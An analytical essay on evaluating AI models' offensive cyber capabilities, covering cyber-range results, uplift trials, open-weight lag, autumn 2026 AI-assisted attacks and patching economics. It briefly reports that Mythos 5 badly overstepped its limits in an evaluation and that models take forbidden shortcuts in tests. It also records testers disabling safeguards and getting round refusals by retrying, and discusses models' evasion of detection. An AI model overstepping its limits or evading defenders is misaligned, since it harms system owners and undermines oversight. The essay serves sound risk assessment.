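Tests by the security firm XBOW suggest that watchful defenders could be a serious obstacle. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's results suffered more when XBOW removed its access to the running system than when it removed the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. An outsider attacking a hospital's website can still probe the running site, so lacking the source code may matter less than sceptics of red-team tests suppose. However, defenders can see this probing, but not an attacker's study of source code.

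Researchers can't easily fill this gap by adding a few detection rules to a practice network. Many organisations use endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual computers for suspicious behaviour. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) point out that the leading products now include AI components that make their own decisions, which differ between vendors and which customers can't inspect. They therefore connected a real product, Microsoft Defender XDR, to a practice network and ran a commercial automated attacker against it.

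The most direct way to measure the effect of defenders is to run the same attacker on the same network with and without them, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) does. Without defenders, its AI attacker succeeded 41–100% of the time, depending on the scenario, and took full control in professional and military-grade exercises with more than 20 machines. The defenders were also AI agents, so that the defence would improve along with the models, whereas a fixed range becomes easier with each new generation of attackers.

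### Zero Energy and other hardened ranges

In April AISI promised to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. It has since delivered part of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

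| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent building the range's network, which is a different task from attacking it.

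These successes are more convincing than those on The Last Ones because nobody had planted a route for the attacker. On The Last Ones, AISI's designers had made sure that an attack was possible. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it is clearly reliable on this network. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would do that only about 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could get into.

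The models also had more access to internal systems than AISI intended, because of a configuration mistake described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, which will show how much the mistake helped.

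Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team monitored the network or responded to the attack. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and internet access. The results are strong evidence that good configuration and automatic controls can fail to stop a model, but they don't show whether the model could have avoided detection by a competent security team.

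Mythos has done less well on hardened ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. Neither model completed the hardest range, which Data Governance Signal's *AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* identifies as Zero Energy. The same article reports that on an easier range, Doing Life, Mythos 5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 3 of 10. The new ranges also differ from The Last Ones in other ways, so the antivirus software may not explain Mythos 5's lower success rate.

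The defence contractor Booz Allen reports a better result for Mythos. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm ran several models against a defended network, and only Mythos gained full administrative control. Booz Allen scored the models from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a false report of success would earn no credit. But sensors stop an attack only if a person or program responds to their alerts. The firm also has an interest in the outcome, since Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to speed up the kind of AI defence work that such contractors do.

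Models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts in tests, which can distort their scores. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 badly overstepped its limits.

### GPT-6 Astra on current software

Irregular, a security testing company, instead gave models real, current products. Each challenge in its FrontierCyber suite has a goal that a computer can check, such as running code on a particular device, and Irregular plants no flaws in the products. The model may have to find a zero-day, or it may be able to use a known flaw in a realistic configuration. In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

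| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty levels were Irregular's predictions, which were not very accurate. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. The Elite challenges do seem to be harder, since neither model solved any.

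Evasion, or avoiding detection, is the result that matters most for defended networks. Astra was no better at it than its predecessor, though it was much better at almost everything else. A model can apparently become far more skilled at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection. However, the last three rows of the table cover only 22 tasks in total, so the evasion scores could change a lot with a different selection of tasks.

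Even with real software, the test set-up can make an attack easier than it would be in practice. Astra found a zero-day in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so on an ordinary computer an attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox. Astra's zero-day in a widely used database didn't depend on a protection being turned off. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could have used it to run commands there.

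Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI says the same model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems", given the right tools and access. These statements can both be true, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, and Astra beat it every time. So the word "hardened" means little in a test report unless the testers list the protections and say whether anyone was responding to alarms.

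### How detection changes the odds

A simple example shows why a weakness at evasion could matter so much. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the model has a 90% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Now suppose the network has defenders, and the model has a 50% chance of avoiding them. The chance of success falls to

0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30

or 30%. The 50% is close to Astra's evasion score, but that score is not an estimate of its chances against a real security team.

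If failures have no consequences, the attacker can simply try again. Five independent attempts at 30% give an 83% chance of at least one success. Defenders change this if a failed attempt alerts them and they shut the attacker out. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and a the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

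p / (p + (1 − p)a)

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out | Chance of eventual success when p is 30% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Good detection thus takes away most of the benefit of cheap repeated attempts, while poor detection barely helps.

The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often untrue on real networks. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A model that doesn't understand how to attack a particular network may keep failing however often it tries, while one that does may succeed nearly every time.

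Detection also protects a single organisation better than it protects everyone. If a criminal gang has a 30% chance of breaking into each of 100 similar hospitals on its first attempt, it will get into about 30 of them, even if every hospital locks it out after one failure. A gang that wants money may not care which hospitals those are. A well-run security team is a stronger defence against a spy who wants one particular database, because breaking in elsewhere doesn't help the spy.

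### Attacks on real companies

Models have already broken into networks that nobody had set up as tests. Booz Allen cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as proof that a model can carry out a complete attack in the real world. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. AISI's phrase "weakly defended" could describe many real organisations, and there is little reason to doubt that success in a cyber range carries over to them. It is less clear that it carries over to networks with good monitoring and people who respond to alerts.

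### Networks cut off from the internet

As a further protection, the US government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet. An attacker can't reach a server on such a network from the internet, so even an excellent exploit for that server is useless until the attacker finds another way in, such as an employee, an infected USB stick, a supplier's software update or a forgotten link between two networks.

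Isolation adds a difficult first stage to the attack chain. If an outsider has a 1 in 20 chance of getting onto the network, the 30% chance in the earlier example falls to 1.5%. Trying again is also harder when each attempt requires recruiting someone or smuggling in a device.

An AI attacker also needs a continuing connection between the model and the target. A model in an outside data centre can't read the results of its commands if the target's network has no route out. A spy would have to run a capable model inside the network, which takes powerful hardware, or carry information out and finished exploits back in by hand. Working by hand would lose most of the speed that makes these models attractive.

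Isolating a network does nothing to stop an attacker who is already inside. It may leave the inside weaker, if administrators rely on it and put off installing patches. Someone must have given Mythos access to the classified systems, so the test skipped the stage that isolation makes hard, which is getting in. If the model did break into almost all of them, an insider or a spy with a foothold and access to a similar model would be a serious threat, while a criminal on the public internet would still have no way to reach them.

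## How much the model adds to what attackers can already do

A spy with a foothold in a classified network is dangerous even without an AI model. The model's uplift is how much more a person can do with it than without it. Unlike capability, which depends on the model alone, uplift also depends on who is using the model and what else they could have used.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

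U = performance with the model / performance without it

Red-team results can show how much a model adds through the ratio of how well people do with it to how well they do without it. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. People working without the model should still have search engines and ordinary software, because real attackers have them.

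### One test result, three attackers

Suppose a red-team test shows that a model can break into a typical hospital's network in an afternoon. Novices, criminal groups and state intelligence services then each use it to attack one hospital. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Attacker | Chance of success without the model | Chance with it | Ratio | Number of such attackers | Extra break-ins |
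|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 15% | 15 | 200 | 28 |
| Criminal group | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 20 | 3 |
| State service | 80% | 85% | 1.06 | 2 | 0.1 |

The novices can't write exploits, so they owe nearly all their success to the model. The criminal groups already have people who can break into networks. The state services have their own specialists and zero-days, and would probably have got in anyway.

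The ratio can mislead when reported alone. The novice's ratio is ten times the criminal group's, yet each gains about 15 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model lets people do something entirely new to them. But in a small trial, one lucky success with the model would produce the same result.

Looking at a single hospital also hides most of what a state service gains. If its staff can attack 5 hospitals a month by hand and 50 with the model, it will get into about 42 a month instead of 4, although its chance against each one barely changes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects this kind of gain in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

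An attacker's alternatives include other AI models. The security executives who called Mythos "not uniquely good" in effect said that it adds little for someone who already has GPT-5.5. That could be true even if both models add a lot for someone who has only a search engine.

### RAND's trial with human participants

The research organisation RAND measured uplift directly in a trial that AISI commissioned. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly assigned half of them to use AI models and the rest to control groups without AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

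The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The challenges formed three attack chains and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI access, and the share of technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

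Suppose that in a hypothetical study, 15 of 40 novices finish a task with AI and 8 of 40 finish it without. The rise is 17.5 points, close to RAND's figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37 points. The result is consistent with the AI making no difference and with it nearly tripling the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that, before calling a model safe, researchers who get a statistically insignificant result also test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

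The harder chains provide even less evidence, because when nearly everyone fails a task, the results can't show whether AI helps a little. RAND did find that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true effect on any one person's speed could be larger.

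Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. RAND therefore measured what ordinary users could get from 2025 chatbots with safeguards in place, conditions close to those a novice attacker would have faced at the time.

The results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports tests of the same challenges on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The tool solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

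Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test novices, who might give up on the installation or fail to notice a frozen process. One model also saved time and money by using changes that a different model had left on a target, so testers who don't reset their targets between runs can overrate the model that goes second.

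The newest models in the original trial came out in August 2025, 16 months ago. If the length of task that the best models can complete had kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would have grown about tenfold since then. The trial's method is still useful, but its estimates are a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

### Why red-team reports seldom include a control group

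According to Vaccaro and colleagues, who are writing mainly about harmful text, red-team testers usually stop as soon as they get harmful output from a model and rarely report what motivated people could have achieved with conventional tools. A team that breaks into a network goes further by using the model's output, but it can't show what the model added unless someone also attacks the same network without the model.

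The network's owner has little reason to pay for a second team, which costs about as much as the first and may find few extra flaws. Secrecy is another obstacle, since companies often publish only a short summary of their tests and outsiders can't repeat them.

A proper trial also needs a lot of people. Vaccaro and colleagues want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. By a standard formula, each group needs about

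n ≈ 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. Detecting a rise from 4% to 20%, a ratio of 5, takes about 100 people per group. Detecting the criminal group's rise from 30% to 45% takes about 260. RAND had fewer than 80 per group, even before it separated novices from technical participants.

Researchers can recruit novices, but they can hardly recruit 500 professional criminals or the staff of a hostile intelligence service. They also can't let participants attack real hospitals, so they use safe substitutes that may not predict real attacks well.

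Large trials take months, and companies release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. These predictions could be wrong if the way the models are used also changes. Between RAND's two reports the models improved, but RAND also switched from chatbots that advised people to an agent that ran commands itself. A formula fitted to the chatbot results might have missed the effect of that switch.

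Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model alone does as well as people using it, the people are contributing little, and even someone with no skill could be dangerous with it. RAND has now tested all three, but the models it gave people were older than the ones it tested alone.

Testers who want a control group must first decide which attacker it represents. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this unstated. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would settle the description before the test, as medical researchers register a trial plan, so that nobody could choose an attacker to suit the result.

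Nobody has published such a description for the classified test of Mythos. If NSA specialists directed the model, the right comparison is with the same specialists working without it. That comparison would show how much Mythos helps a skilled state service, but would show almost nothing about its value to a novice.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Government testers often switch off a model's safeguards before they measure its hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this with American models to reduce refusals and see the most the models could do. AISI did the same with the Astra models on Zero Energy, and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

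Testing a model without its safeguards is a sensible way to find out what would happen if they failed or somebody stole the model, but it overstates what a person with an ordinary subscription can do. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) reports that every leading US provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. But models that refuse to carry out an attack may still help find vulnerabilities, and many of RAND's participants kept asking after a refusal.

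Attackers who can't get past these restrictions can turn to open-weight models, whose safeguards gave AISI little trouble. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by trying again.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 months on short hacking tasks and 7 months on cyber ranges, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the range result less because it used only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underrate them.

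Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI. CAISI's account of the results shows a large gap.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Full attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best public models |

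Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well below the leading US models, but it was the best open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 24% and reached only step 11 on The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the agencies tested it.

The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares the models' abilities and doesn't show how useful each would be to a criminal. Someone who can't get past an American model's refusals would get more help from a model that reaches step 17 than from one that could reach step 28 but refuses the task.

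Two newer assessments suggest that the lag has not changed much. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks. In the other, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 in December and found that they did about equally well.

| Assessment | Open-weight model | Closed model or period it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
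| AISI, July, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

The lag differs between skills, which a single figure hides. Mythos Preview could write complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in spring 2026, but Kimi K3 could not write one in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success on the ranges doesn't show that it has caught up on exploits, because an attacker can often get through a company network by using stolen passwords and taking advantage of poor settings.

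Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length range attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The much more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack and refused none of the tasks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

The uplift from Mythos therefore shrinks over time. In June, an attacker who stole Mythos 5 would have had a model that no open-weight model could match. By late November, the attacker could have downloaded an open-weight model that did about as well on AISI's new ranges. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

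### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, British officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two official statements may differ because victims reported incidents late, or because the earlier one covered only attacks on newly discovered flaws.

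Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. It was originally a tool for authorised penetration tests. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an FBI bulletin that dates criminal use of ARTEX to at least August, a month after the program's release. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

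ARTEX's developer took the program off GitHub in October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate red teams, so the count measures how widely people have adopted the tool, not the number of attacks.

The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that campaigns since at least October had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, and that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not name victims or culprits or say how many incidents there were. It sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI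 says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

The British and American agencies describe the uplift differently. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC says that attackers are exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools give a typical attacker "no new capability". Attackers instead gain speed, persistence and low cost. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on many targets at once. Both can be right, because the same program may only save time for an experienced criminal while giving a novice new abilities.

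Neither agency has a control group. Attackers might have broken into some victims' systems anyway, perhaps a few weeks later and by hand. The NCSC also says current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so investigators may recognise clumsy AI attacks and miss careful ones.

Little is publicly known about which models the attackers used. The NCSC mentions only "cheap, capable open models" and "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. A reseller's customers could be using a leading American model, though they are less likely to be using Mythos, because Anthropic vets the organisations that receive it.

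The attacks support part of the case for treating red-team results as a warning, because criminals took a tool built for authorised tests and used it within weeks. But the attacks provide almost no evidence about what Mythos can do. Criminals using other models would probably have found forgotten keys and unprotected servers this autumn whether Mythos could break into nearly every classified system or hardly any.

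## How the value of fixing flaws is weighed against misuse

A model can help attackers a great deal and still make software safer overall, if defenders use it first to fix flaws that attackers would have used. People who see red-team tests as defensive exercises count the attacks prevented by fixing flaws, while those who see them as warnings count the attacks that could follow once criminals or spies get a similar model. Writing each count as a sum shows which numbers the disagreement depends on.

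### The benefit and harm sums

The benefit of using a model to search for flaws is roughly

benefit = flaws defenders find × chance that attackers would otherwise have used each × share of systems patched in time × loss per flaw

and the harm from misuse is roughly

harm = chance that attackers get a comparable model × flaws they use before patching × loss per flaw

Suppose defenders find 400 flaws. Attackers would otherwise have used 5% of them, and 80% of systems get the patches in time. Attackers have a 50% chance of getting a comparable model, which would let them use 20 flaws before patching. If the loss per flaw is 1, then

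benefit = 400 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 16

harm = 0.5 × 20 = 10

and the model does more good than harm. If only 40% of systems get the patches in time, the benefit falls to 8 and the model does more harm than good. The real effect of slow patching would be larger, because it would also leave attackers with more flaws to use.

Harm from misuse counts against releasing a model only if withholding the model would reduce that harm. If attackers will have an equally good open-weight model within months, keeping Mythos from defenders would stop them from using it to fix flaws and prevent little of the harm.

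The sums also don't show who bears the loss. A bank with a large security team might install every patch within days, while a small hospital falls further behind with each new batch. The total could then be positive even though the hospital is worse off.

Some systems never get a patch. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) calls flaws "immortal" when they are in products whose makers no longer issue updates. IAPS describes the same problem in older industrial equipment. In the patching survey it cites, 48% of respondents named a lack of staff or expertise as a main barrier, and 47% named worries about downtime. Finding more flaws in a hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business helps only if the hospital can isolate or replace the scanner.

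When one flaw is fixed, an attacker may also switch to another. Ablon and Bogart point out that if software usually contains another usable flaw, disclosing one gives the software's users only modest protection. Adding up the benefits of fixes would then overstate their value, because the sum counts each fixed flaw as a loss avoided.

### Rescorla's argument against disclosure

Fixing a flaw can increase the number of attacks, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. In 2004, Rescorla used this possibility in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* to question whether searching for flaws does any good.

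He imagines a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in widely used software. If the researcher tells the maker, attackers learn of the flaw when the patch comes out and break into machines that lack it, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again, and it will cost nothing. But an attacker might find it and use it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The maker then releases a patch and the public attacks follow as well. If p_r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected loss only when

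p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p_r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla then looked for signs that years of searching had made software safer. Using public vulnerability records, he could not rule out that people were finding flaws in each program at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were practically endless. Even by his most favourable estimate, half of a program's flaws would remain after about two and a half years. He concluded that little evidence showed disclosure was worthwhile.

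His argument depends heavily on slow patching. Most phones and web browsers now update themselves, so C_pub is much smaller than it was in 2004. The argument still applies quite well to hospital equipment and factory controllers.

### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers have since measured rediscovery directly. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group that had developed them in private between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted duplicate reports from different people among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL.

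| Source | What it counts | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Privately held flaws that outsiders found and disclosed | 0.9% within 90 days, 5.8% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws that at least two parties reported | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

The private flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rate is low because private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods from people who report flaws publicly.

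The benefit calculation should use the chance that an attacker would find the flaw and exploit it, which neither figure measures. Both studies miss attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, which biases the rates downward. But many of the people who rediscover flaws are defenders, and attackers don't use every flaw they find, which biases the rates upward. The 5% in the example is only a plausible guess for the years before AI.

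### Whether AI makes rediscovery likelier

Software maintainers think AI has made rediscovery much more common. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" from people finding the same things with the same tools. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, saw independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period when maintainers prepare a patch in secret. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that about a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

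A third is far above the rates from 2017, but it is one developer's rough estimate for one program. Duplicates would also become more common if more people searched, even if each found flaws no more easily than before.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could rediscover known flaws under fixed conditions. The researchers took 95 flaws that AISLE had found with AI in eight open-source projects, and gave ten cheap models the vulnerable versions of the code. A model got credit only if it identified the same code, cause, method of attack and consequence. With four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95. Together, the ten models found 85.

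The researchers work for AISLE, which sells this kind of search, and their test was easier than a real search. They told each model which files to examine, usually about 900 lines in total. An AI system had also already found all 95 flaws, so the set contains none that AI can't find.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* reports much lower rediscovery rates for flaws linked to Mythos, even though it also assigned the models the right file. GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws, Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

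The programming language may explain part of the difference. In Simecek and colleagues' test, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, which is common on websites, but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating-system code. The flaws linked to Mythos were in C. AI has probably made ordinary website flaws much more likely to be rediscovered, with a smaller effect on the difficult flaws that made Mythos famous.

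The effect of more rediscovery on the value of a defender's search depends on who else would find the flaws. If the chance that attackers would use each flaw rises from 5% to 15%, the benefit in the example triples to 48. But if another defender would have reported the flaw two weeks later, the first defender has gained only two weeks of protection. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

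### Project Glasswing's patching record

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 potential flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Few of them have led to a patch, according to Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Judged real by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 rated high or critical | 6,009 of 6,376 of any severity |
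| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The November figures also include flaws that other Claude models found. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while the total reported grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

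This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and many of the reports were recent. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms that need no patch.

The records also have errors. In late August, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws but its detailed ledger only 202. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that its total of reported flaws fell between October and November because many turned out to duplicate its own findings.

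Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check findings, write reports and design patches. In May it said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. An attacker with a similar model would have less checking to do, because a false alarm would only waste the attacker's time and a single working exploit may be enough.

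Users are also often slow to install patches. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found patches for programs on office computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. It also cites a study in which about 7% of security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

The 80% in the worked example therefore looks far too high for Glasswing's open-source findings so far. If maintainers patch 12% of the flaws and 80% of users install those patches in time, the effective share is just under 10% and the benefit falls from 16 to about 2. The benefit will rise as more patches come out.

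### How quickly attackers use new flaws

The benefit sum assumes that attackers are no more likely to use a flaw after the patch reveals it. Rescorla's argument suggests dropping that assumption. Let q be the chance that attackers use a flaw once its patch is public. Without the search, attackers would use 5% of the flaws against every system. With it, they use a share q of the flaws, but only against the 20% of systems that lack the patch. The benefit becomes

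400 × (0.05 − 0.2q)

| Chance that attackers use a flaw after the patch (q) | Benefit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 |
| 15% | 8 |
| 25% | 0 |

In tests, Mythos Preview turned some patches into working exploits within hours, so q could rise a lot. But public records from 2026 don't yet show a large rise. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) cites figures for the first half of the year from the security firm VulnCheck, which show that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws.

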